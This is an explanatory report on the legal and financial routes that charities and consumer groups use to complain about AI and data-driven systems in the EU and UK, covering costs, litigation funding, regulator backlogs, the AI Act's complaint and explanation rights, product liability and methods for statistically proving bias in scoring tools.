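Anyone can petition the FTC for free, but a charity has to pay someone to test the chatbots and write the complaint. Hardly any of the organisations in these cases have published what they spent. The table compares the cases and marks missing sums as unknown. It leaves out Ofcom's scheme for online services, which had received no complaints at the last published count.

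| Case | Filing to first result | Organisations | Skills needed | Who paid | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens Advice on PPI, 2005 | Just under 90 days | 1 | Debt casework, policy research | The charity; sum unknown | A market study, and a sales ban in 2012 |
| Citizens Advice on the loyalty penalty, 2018 | 82 days | 1 | Economics | The charity; sum unknown | Recommendations, and a ban in home and motor insurance in 2022 |
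| SyRI, 2018 | 22 months | 6, and two authors | Human rights law | Unknown | The court removed SyRI's legal basis |
| French benefits score, 2024 | No ruling after two years | 15, later 25 | Document requests, statistics, coding, law | Unknown | No order yet; the fund published its new model |
| Facebook job advertisements, 2023 | 20 months (Netherlands), 28 months (France) | 2 and 3 | Buying test advertisements, equality law | Global Witness bought the advertisements; sum unknown | Two non-binding findings |
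| Mobley v Workday, 2023 | 11 months (dismissed), 17 months (revived) | None | Employment law, statistics | Private lawyers; sum unknown | No change to the software yet |
| DeepMind patients, 2022 | About a year | None | Privacy law | The claimant's side; sum unknown | The court struck out the claim |
| VZ NRW v Meta, 2025 | 11 days | 1 | Data protection law | VZ NRW; sum unknown | The court refused an injunction |
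| Offlimits v xAI, 2026 | 30 days | 1 | Chatbot testing, privacy law | Offlimits; sum unknown, €2,226.57 awarded | An order with daily penalties |
| Therapist chatbots, 2025 | No public FTC reply after 18 months | 22 | Chatbot testing, consumer law | The complainants; sum unknown | A Texas investigation, possibly for other reasons |

How quickly a complaint got an answer depended mostly on the procedure. The quickest answers came from judges in urgent proceedings and from regulators with a 90-day limit. Having a large coalition seems to have made little difference: one foundation got an order against xAI in a month, while 25 organisations are still waiting for a ruling in Paris. A quick answer can be a refusal, as VZ NRW found, or a promise of more research, as in the PPI case.

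### What noyb spends

Few figures on money are available, but the Vienna privacy group noyb, which complained about ChatGPT and Meta, publishes its income and spending. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists income of €1,558,856 and spending of €1,278,225, about 80% of it on staff. The group had a team of 20. Three quarters of its income came from supporting members' fees and one-off donations.

Noyb filed 21 complaints during the year and had 460 cases pending at the end of it. It lists more than 50 others as "closed, withdrawn or lost by authorities", so about one in ten of roughly 510 cases had ended. Noyb does not give a success rate, and nobody can calculate one from these figures because that category may combine victories with complaints noyb gave up.

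Its spending comes to about €2,500 for each of the 510 cases. That is too low for a case that needs active work, because many of the 510 were waiting for an authority to act. Dividing the spending by the 21 new complaints gives about €61,000 each, which is too high because the staff also worked on old cases, maintained a database of court decisions and campaigned against changes to the GDPR.

noyb relies on donations, so it says it has to spend its money on cases with a high chance of success, though it takes some risks to settle unclear points of law. This is sensible, but harms that are expensive to prove may go without a complaint as a result.

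Noyb gathered evidence fairly cheaply for its case against the credit-scoring company CRIF. In June 2025 it asked people in Austria to let it obtain their files, which the GDPR entitles them to see. More than 2,400 agreed, and noyb obtained over 28,000 scores. Men scored significantly worse than women, and people in cities worse than people in the countryside. No one could have discovered this from their own file alone. The volunteers may not be typical Austrians, though, and noyb still needed a professor of financial mathematics to test whether the scores matched people's finances.

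Fines go to the state, so they do not replenish the budget of the organisation that complained. Noyb says its work has led to €2 billion in fines, many of them still uncollected because of appeals. It received none of the €325 million that the French authority fined Google over advertisements in Gmail inboxes, although it had made the complaint.

A victory may also cover very few people. Noyb complained about the Austrian credit agency KSV1870 on behalf of a man whom an energy company had automatically turned down. The authority found that the agency had broken the ban on fully automated decisions, and prohibited it from running such checks on the man's data without his consent. The prohibition protects only him, although the reasoning would apply to other customers.

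### A court's award and a lawyer's bill

Offlimits won almost everything it asked for against xAI and X, and the judge awarded it €2,226.57 in costs. Dutch civil courts normally calculate the lawyer's part of a costs award from a scale that sets an amount for each step in the case, whatever the lawyer charged. The award also has to cover the court fee and the delivery of the summonses.

At an assumed rate of €250 an hour, the award of €2,226.57 would pay for less than nine hours of a lawyer's time. If Offlimits's lawyers spent 150 hours on the case against the three companies, the bill would be €37,500 and the award would cover about 6% of it. The real bill is unknown, and the lawyers may have charged a reduced rate or nothing.

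The fixed scale helps charities by also limiting what they owe if they lose. If Offlimits had lost, it would probably have owed the companies a similarly modest sum, however much they had spent on lawyers. In England the loser usually pays a large part of the winner's actual costs. An English charity can therefore recover more if it wins, but it could go bankrupt if it loses to a technology company.

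### Why funders want damages

Some claimants avoid this risk by using a *litigation funder*, an investor that pays for a lawsuit in return for a share of any money it recovers. The funder usually pays the lawyers and experts and arranges insurance against the other side's costs. If the case fails, the funder loses its investment.

A funder that spends £10 million on a case with a 50% chance of success needs at least £20 million from a win to break even on average, before allowing for the years it has to wait. If it takes 25% of the damages, they have to total at least £80 million. That is £20 each for a group of 4 million people, or £20,000 each for a group of 4,000. A small loss spread over millions of people can therefore attract an investor, while a more serious loss to a few thousand may not.

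An injunction produces no damages to share, so the funder would lose its £10 million even if the case succeeded. Penalty payments like those in the Grok case don't solve this, because a company owes them only if it loses and then disobeys the order.

Funding therefore pushes claimants to seek damages, which were the weak point of the claims against Google over iPhone tracking and DeepMind's use of patient records. Claims for injunctions avoid that weakness but need donations or public money.

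### The PACCAR dispute

Even claims for damages have become harder to fund in Britain. In July 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled in a case involving the truck maker PACCAR that a funding contract is a *damages-based agreement* if the funder receives a percentage of the damages. Bloomberg Government's *UK Government to Reverse PACCAR Ruling* (2025) says this made many existing contracts unenforceable, because they did not follow the rules for such agreements, which funders had thought did not apply to them. Legal Futures' *Second time lucky as government agrees to reverse PACCAR* explains that the law also bans these agreements in opt-out actions before the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

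Funders rewrote their contracts to give themselves a multiple of their investment, and the Court of Appeal accepted this in July 2025. But research cited by Legal Futures found that new collective actions at the tribunal fell to three in 2025, mainly because of PACCAR. Disappointing results may also have discouraged investors. In the best-known case, against Mastercard, a claim once valued at about £14 billion settled for £200 million.

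The Ministry of Justice promised in December 2025 to reverse the ruling by legislation. Dechert's *UK Government to Legislate on Litigation Funding* notes that the change would apply only to the future, leaving older contracts open to dispute. Tyler's *Litigation Funding Agreements* (2026) reports that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, listed 37 bills but none on this subject. No bill seems to have followed by early December 2026. The delay matters for data claims because competition law is the main route left for British opt-out actions, which normally need a funder.

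There seems to be no official total of cases brought under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, and member states do not have to send the European Commission their first figures until June 2027. Those figures will cover only concluded actions, so they will leave out any still under way. The 95 Dutch actions counted between 2020 and April 2025 are a poor substitute, since the Dutch law covers much more than the Directive. Noyb became a qualified entity in 2024 and filed its first action, against CRIF, in June 2026, which suggests that organisations need time to prepare.

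### Years in the queue

Complaining to a data protection authority usually costs less than going to court, but it can take much longer. In January 2019 noyb filed a complaint it thought was simple, that YouTube had given a user only a fraction of the data it held about him. The Austrian authority ordered YouTube to comply in late August 2025, more than six and a half years later. The French authority took almost six years to fine the publisher Condé Nast €750,000 over cookies on *Vanity Fair*'s website. A German authority that had received a complaint in August 2021 issued a 12-page decision in which it explained that it could not yet rule on the case.

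Some authorities are short of staff. E+H's *Data Protection Supervision 2025* reports that the Austrian authority had 58 staff at the end of 2025 and expected its budget to fall from €6.1 million to €5.9 million. EDRi's *Budget cuts incapacitate Austrian DPA* (2025) contrasts the 3,813 complaints the authority received in 2024 with the 62 fines it imposed. A justified complaint need not end in a fine, so this comparison may understate the authority's effectiveness.

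Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta, Google and many other technology companies for the EU, is better off. It had 295 staff and €29.12 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That sum is about 23 times what noyb spent. The Irish authority concluded four large inquiries and 208 cross-border complaints that year.

A new EU regulation sets deadlines for cross-border cases. An authority will normally have 15 months to investigate and propose a decision, or 12 months under a simplified procedure, and it can take another 12 months if the case is complex. Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains that the regulation applies only to cases lodged or opened after 2 April 2027, and not to purely domestic ones. An authority that received a complex complaint later that month could therefore take until July 2029 just to propose a decision.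 That would still be faster than the YouTube case, but the deadlines will not apply to the 460 cases noyb already has pending.

### Complaints written with AI

The deadlines will start to apply just as many authorities are receiving far more complaints. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) reported that it took on 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734. The total for new cases includes requests for advice, so it overstates the number of complaints. The Commission's chairperson said many complainants had used AI, which made their documents longer and more complex. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that the Commission was on course for more than 20,000 cases in 2026 and was asking people to keep their submissions short.

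The sharpest increase was at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. It received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 the year before, and linked the increase to AI tools. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* that only 133 were admissible, up 23%. Officials therefore had to read and reject nearly 2,600 complaints, up from about 450, while the number they could act on rose by about 25. Many of the rejected complaints presumably came from people whom chatbots had sent to the wrong office.

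The European Ombudsman, which investigates poor administration by EU bodies, also received 54% more complaints in 2025. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* quotes the Ombudsman's explanation that AI tools now suggest the office to people looking for help.

AI's contribution to the growth is uncertain. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in requests to public bodies in 11 countries, including ten in complaints to regulators. It includes a surge only if officials or another reputable source had already blamed AI for it, so it cannot show how often AI is the cause. Britain's public service ombudsmen name AI as one cause, alongside overstretched services and greater public awareness, according to PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*. For *Generative complaints*,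 Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad rise, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's part in it.

In principle, the surge makes collective complaints more useful. If 3,000 people object to the same credit score, an authority has to answer 3,000 letters about one question, and a single well-researched complaint could settle it for everyone. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that ombudsmen should have more support to fix problems collectively. An established organisation has also normally checked its facts and law, whereas chatbots sometimes cite laws that don't exist.

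A regulator may not read a stronger complaint any sooner than a weaker one. British regulators must respond to a super-complaint within 90 days, so it doesn't wait behind thousands of letters. Petitions to the FTC and Noyb's GDPR complaints have no such priority.

Attempts to control the surge could make this worse. Schmitz and colleagues find that fees and limits on submissions are the quickest response for governments, but warn that they restrict access to public services. A limit on complaints per sender would affect noyb long before it affected someone with a single grievance. The GDPR already lets authorities refuse excessive requests, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2025 that an authority must show abusive intent, not just a large number of complaints. The case concerned an Austrian who had sent 77 complaints in about 20 months.

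The surge also makes complaints harder to use as evidence. The similarities between Citizens Advice's PPI cases were useful evidence because different advisers had written them up. Two people who ask the same chatbot for help may send nearly identical letters about different problems. A regulator looking for patterns will need to check what happened to each person, as good advice charities already do.

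For these reasons, vetted complaints are probably more useful to regulators than they were before chatbots, but only the super-complaint schemes reliably keep them from waiting in the queue with other complaints.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

A complaint can succeed in several countries and still change very little. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and says it has more than 60 billion. A customer uploads a person's picture and receives other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. Clearview promotes the service mainly to the police. Most of the people in its database have no reason to know they are there. The New York Times revealed the practice in January 2020.

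In May 2021 noyb, Privacy International and two other groups filed coordinated complaints against Clearview with the authorities in Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria. The authorities largely upheld the complaints. According to noyb, France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have imposed fines of roughly €100 million in total, Austria found that Clearview had acted illegally, and several authorities banned the processing. Clearview ignored these decisions without challenging any of them, and noyb says the authorities have not found a way to enforce the fines or the bans. No payment seems to have been publicly reported.

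Clearview did fight the British decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power to do either, because Clearview's activities fell outside the scope of data protection law (11KBW, *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*). The ICO appealed, Privacy International intervened, and on 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal decided in the ICO's favour in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025).

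That ruling established only that the ICO had the power to act. The lower tribunal still has to consider Clearview's objections to the fine itself, according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal*. An update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that Clearview got permission in December 2025 to challenge the ruling on the ICO's power in the Court of Appeal. No further ruling seems to have been reported by early December 2026, more than five years after the complaints.

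Noyb has since tried to put pressure on Clearview's managers. In October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors under a national law that makes some data protection violations a crime. If the prosecution succeeded, executives could face prison, especially if they travelled to Europe. That risk may worry them more than a fine that no European authority can collect. Meta and X are easier to reach because they run their European platforms through Irish companies and have European advertising income to lose.

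## Whether these routes fit opaque, widely used AI models

Clearview's opponents complained under data protection law because in 2021 the EU had no law written for AI. It has one now, and from 9 December 2026 new rules on defective products will also cover software. Both help people who want to complain about an AI system or get evidence from the company behind it. But the provisions that would help most against secret scoring systems either take effect late or don't cover the people those systems rank.

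### What the AI Act gives complainants

Article 85 of the AI Act lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act complain to a *market surveillance authority*, a national regulator that checks whether products meet EU rules. A charity is a legal person, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants need no specific interest in the matter. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* requires the authority to take complaints "into account" and handle them under its own procedures, but sets no deadline and does not require a reply. In that respect, an Article 85 complaint is closer to a petition to the FTC than to a super-complaint.

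Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on output from a high-risk system. High-risk systems here are those listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services, including public benefits. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must then explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

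BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, campaigned for this right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people cannot challenge a decision if they don't know why a company made it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an essay on what the article would add to the explanation right that many lawyers already find in the GDPR. The main addition is probably that the article clearly covers cases where a human makes the final decision.

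An explanation of one decision still does not show how the tool treated other applicants. The woman in the screening example might learn that the tool gave her a low grade because of a gap in her career, but not that it accepted 12% of one group and 8% of the other. To find that difference, an organisation would have to collect explanations from hundreds of applicants, as noyb did with credit files, and look for a pattern.

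Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that qualified entities can enforce under the Representative Actions Directive. Amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new ones:

| Article | What it allows | Applies from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
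| 85 | Anyone can complain to an authority | 2 August 2026 | No duty to reply |
| 86 | A person can ask the deployer for an explanation | 2 August 2026, but probably of little use before 2 December 2027 | Annex III systems only |
| 110 | Qualified entities can sue over breaches of the Act | 27 July 2026 | Consumers only |

Article 86 has a second date because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a deployer can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The delay also weakens the other two articles. An organisation can already complain about a prohibited practice, such as offering an undressing tool, but not yet about a recruitment tool whose provider failed to meet the high-risk requirements.

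Some systems will stay exempt for longer. Under the amended Act, as published by EUR-Lex, the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged, but those for private employers have no such deadline. Most AI companies update their products often, so many will lose this exemption. A complainant might still have to show that an update was significant, which would depend on evidence the provider holds.

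A charity may also struggle to find out where to complain. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in the summer of 2026, found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a contact authority without conditions. Three more had done so provisionally.

Complaints about the best-known chatbots should go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The amendments made it the sole enforcer for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. It can use its powers after an Article 85 complaint, even before opening a formal investigation. It can also order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and preserve the relevant data.

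The AI Office does not have to answer the charity, but if a national authority sends it a reasoned request about a company, it must state within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. The charity could therefore try to persuade a national authority to adopt its evidence. This would be an indirect super-complaint, and it would fail if the authority did not find the suspicion well founded.

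### Compensation for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it treats AI and other software as products. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, 2026). Each country has to pass its own law to apply it. By August only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025, later updated). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not sent parliament a bill on 4 December.

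Under the Directive, if claimants present facts that make their claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds. Chambers' *Defective by Design* notes that the order must be necessary and proportionate, and that the court must consider trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court may presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, as Taylor Wessing explains.

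Freeman and colleagues describe three other presumptions:

1. If an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use causes the damage, the court may presume a defect.
2. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect, the court may presume that the defect caused it.
3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant must show that what she wants the court to presume is likely.

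The third presumption is the most relevant to AI. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, an injured person should not have to explain how the system works or why that makes causation hard to establish.

However, a claimant still has a lot to prove under a "likely" standard. In the earlier example of a chatbot that caused 30 of 630 suicides, the chance that the chatbot caused any one death would be less than 5%, so statistics alone would not make causation likely. Parents would need evidence specific to their child, such as a saved conversation.

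Evidence about many people could help more with proving a defect. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker from a product group that failed unusually often could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. If judges apply the same reasoning to AI, an organisation that proves a model gives dangerous advice unusually often would help every claimant injured by that advice. A qualified entity could also bring their claims in a single action, because the Representative Actions Directive covers product liability.

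None of this helps a rejected job applicant, because the Directive covers only death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property and loss of data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the Directive does not cover lost money. According to the Directive's preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might also have helped her. It covered fault-based claims, including for discrimination, and would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain and let courts presume a causal link in some cases. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants therefore rely on each country's ordinary law on fault, which the new product rules in *Directive 2024/2853* (EUR-Lex, 2024) leave in place.

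The idea has since returned. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new approach. But in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

### Groups that exist only inside a model

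Nikiforov argued in a 2026 post for the legal blog Transformative Private Law that some victims of AI aren't covered by any of these laws. These victims belong to *inferred groups*, such as "likely defaulters", which, unlike trade unions or ethnic minorities, exist only because a model has sorted people that way. A group's members may change from week to week and usually don't know they belong to it.

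The AI Act recognises risks to "groups of persons" but does not let those groups sue. The Representative Actions Directive protects consumers, and the GDPR protects people identifiable from their data. Nikiforov concludes that the EU can recognise a risk to an inferred group in advance and still leave the group's members without compensation when the harm occurs.

One test case is a hypothetical recruitment tool that ranks 10,000 applicants and labels 1,500 of them "likely to leave within a year". Most of the 1,500 have had several short jobs and live far from the office. The employer never reads their applications.

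Neither these applicants nor benefit claimants are consumers, so a qualified entity cannot use the Representative Actions Directive for them, and Article 110 of the AI Act does not change that. The product liability rules do not cover a lost job. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, anyone could complain to an authority under Article 85, but a complaint would not bring the applicants any money.

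The GDPR does cover the 1,500 applicants, because the tool attached its label to each applicant's own file. Where national law allows actions without a mandate, an organisation could therefore seek an injunction for all of them, but not compensation. Nikiforov accepts that injunctions can protect inferred groups. So for systems that rank named people, the gap is mainly in compensation and in countries that have not allowed actions without a mandate.

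The gap is wider if the system never uses personal data. A benefits agency might use anonymous statistics to choose which streets to inspect. The GDPR would not apply until inspectors opened individual files, and by then the agency would already have made its unfair choice of streets.

A better procedure, such as allowing more organisations to sue, also cannot help if the treatment is lawful. Discrimination law protects characteristics such as sex and ethnicity, but not a long commute. If women were overrepresented among the 1,500 applicants, an organisation could argue that the label discriminated indirectly. If the applicants had only a long commute in common, it would have to find another breach, such as inaccurate or unfair use of their data.

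### How to prove what a changing system did

Many AI models give different answers to the same question. Suppose a tool scores CVs out of 100, and the score for an identical CV typically varies by 5 points between runs. A tester submits one CV under a man's name and then under a woman's. If the tool marks the woman down by 1 point on average, the random difference between two runs, typically √2 × 5 ≈ 7 points, will usually hide it. For the gap to be three standard errors wide, the tester needs

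2 × 5² × 3² / 1² = 450

runs of each version. A script could do this in a day on a public model or a service that sells access. If the company sells the tool only to employers, the tester needs a cooperative customer, or a court or regulator that can make the company run the test. Even 450 runs cannot recreate the one that rejected a particular applicant. For that, she needs the company's own record.

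A company can also replace a model between the test and the hearing. Testers of a public chatbot can save dated transcripts and repeat the test after each update. If the developer lets people download the model, testers can keep a copy of the old version. Testers who cannot access a system need the provider's records, and they depend on disclosure or a regulator to get them.

Those records should improve when the high-risk rules apply. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers will have to document how each version relates to earlier ones and any relevant changes, and keep signed and dated test reports. They must also record how accurate the system is for specific groups of people. These figures could reveal a problem, although they would not include the acceptance rate that the rejected applicant lacks. Providers have to show these documents to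 authorities, not to the public.

Logs of individual decisions usually belong to the provider or the deployer. If the deployer is a public body, campaigners can request statistics about its decisions, as they did in France. People can also ask any company for their own data under the GDPR and pool the answers. Otherwise, an organisation has to rely on court-ordered disclosure. A charity usually wants a table of results by sex or age rather than millions of log entries, and the company may never have made such a table. National product liability laws differ on whether a court can order a defendant to produce a new document. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile one from existing information, while Finland's limits them to evidence that already exists.

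Organisations also need to act quickly, because the AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for a minimum of only six months, and a lawsuit can easily take longer. They should therefore begin by asking for an order to preserve the logs, which the AI Office can make for the systems it supervises.

A company may reply that it never recorded applicants' ethnicity and so cannot calculate the gap. The 2026 amendments weaken this excuse. Future of Privacy Forum explains that providers and deployers of any AI system may now process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They are not required to do so, however, and a company that expects an embarrassing result has a reason not to calculate the gap.

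When one company makes the system and another uses it, each can blame the other, as Workday and its customers have shown. Article 86 of the AI Act does not solve this, because the explanation comes from the deployer, who may know little about the model. Disclosure works better if the judge can order both companies to produce evidence, as the Representative Actions Directive allows in consumer cases. Information about public bodies' systems will also be cheaper to get, because these bodies will have to register their high-risk systems in an EU database, with a link to the provider's entry and a summary of how the system might affect people's rights. Outside sensitive areas such as policing, anyone should be able to read these entries.

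Finding the responsible company is easier when a product injures someone. ActuIA explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even without proof of fault, so the injured person does not have to work out who built the model inside it.

Many services may also rely on a single model. Suppose ten employers each interview the top 10% of applicants. If their rankings are independent, somebody with an average chance at each has a 35% chance of ten rejections:

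0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer interviews one applicant in ten. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the same 90% of applicants get ten rejections. Each employer's interview rate stays the same, so none of them sees anything unusual in its own figures.

Testing the public version of a model can reveal a fault that these services share. But each service adds its own instructions and perhaps its own training data, so an employer can say that its version behaves differently. To answer that, an organisation needs to buy access to the service itself or obtain the provider's documentation, which must describe any model the provider took from another company and how the provider modified it. If the fault does come from the shared model, it makes sense to complain about the developer, because one correction could reach all ten employers.

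### Proposals for better access

The simplest reform would be a super-complaint right under the AI Act. Approved organisations could be given the right that national authorities already have to a reasoned answer from the AI Office within four months. This would probably not overwhelm officials, because British consumer groups have made less than one super-complaint a year. A weaker version would give priority to Article 85 complaints from organisations that represent affected groups. National authorities could adopt it through their own guidance, without a change to the Act.

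Another proposal is to let organisations act without a mandate in every EU country, and to extend representative actions to workers, students and benefit claimants. Nikiforov would also favour opt-out claims, including for people who live abroad. Opt-out claims would help people who do not know they have been harmed, but the GDPR's restriction on compensation without a mandate would have to change first.

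Nikiforov also suggests making it easier to show public support, citing a Dutch privacy case against Oracle and Salesforce in which "likes" on a web page counted as support. For secret scores, it would be better to drop the numbers test for injunctions, as the Amsterdam judge did for Offlimits.

Dividing claimants into categories seems more useful. In a case like the one against DeepMind, separate categories for patients with extensive, limited and trivial records would stop the weakest claim from setting the value of all the others. The court would still need a reliable way to decide who belonged in each.

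Independent researchers could gather some of the evidence that complaints need. The Digital Services Act already lets researchers vetted by a national regulator apply for data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. A similar right for AI could let a university team analyse a recruitment tool's logs on the provider's own computers and publish only the totals. Charities could then use the results without seeing anyone's job application. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors for the systems it supervises, but it chooses when to do so and has no duty to share their findings with anyone except other authorities.

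Capellà i Ricart proposes that public bodies take the lead. EU directives from 2024 require every member state to let its equality body take part in court cases, but not necessarily to let it sue without an identified victim. French law now lets the public prosecutor bring a group action to stop an unlawful practice. Under the amended AI Act, equality bodies can obtain documentation about AI systems from the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. A charity that found a suspicious pattern could report it to an equality body and ask that body to request the documents.

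### Objections to wider complaint rights

Businesses worry, with reason, that easier access would produce speculative claims. If campaigners test 100 fair systems at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look biased by chance, and the other 95 results may go unreported. A good remedy is to require a second test on new data before the complaint, since only about one fair system in 400 would fail both. Regulators can also reject weak evidence, and the risk of paying the winner's costs discourages weak lawsuits. These safeguards suit complaints and injunctions better than large damages claims, which could push a company to settle even if it had done nothing wrong.

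A company could also face several proceedings over one system. A recruitment tool could come before a data protection authority, a market surveillance authority, an equality body and a court, and each could ask for similar documents and reach a different conclusion. Supporters of wider access can answer that these bodies apply different laws, since a tool can be accurate and well documented and still use data unlawfully. But that doesn't justify making a company answer the same questions four times. The amended AI Act requires market surveillance authorities and equality bodies to cooperate and exchange information, and regulators could pause their work when a court is about to decide the same point. Duplicate proceedings are a weak objection in countries that have not yet appointed an authority to receive complaints.

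The objection about money is harder to answer, because organisations choose their own cases and those with funds decide which harms get attention. Capellà i Ricart cites criticism that data protection campaigns mostly serve a relatively privileged majority and neglect minorities. Ireland fits this pattern to some extent. Matheson's *The Representative Actions Directive and the rise of artificial intelligence* lists Ireland's three qualified entities as noyb, Digital Rights Ireland and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and the country's first representative action concerns online advertising. That is a legitimate subject, but people on low incomes may care more about a score that affects their benefits.

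Excluding these groups would not lead anyone else to take part. Public bodies could fill some of the gaps, but they have their own priorities, which a new government can change, as happened at the American employment commission. Public money for smaller organisations would address the problem more directly. Fines from the AI Office currently go into the EU's general budget, and part of that money could fund grants to groups that represent job applicants, tenants or benefit claimants. An independent panel would have to award the grants before anyone knew the outcome of a case, so that no group had a financial reason to seek the largest fine.
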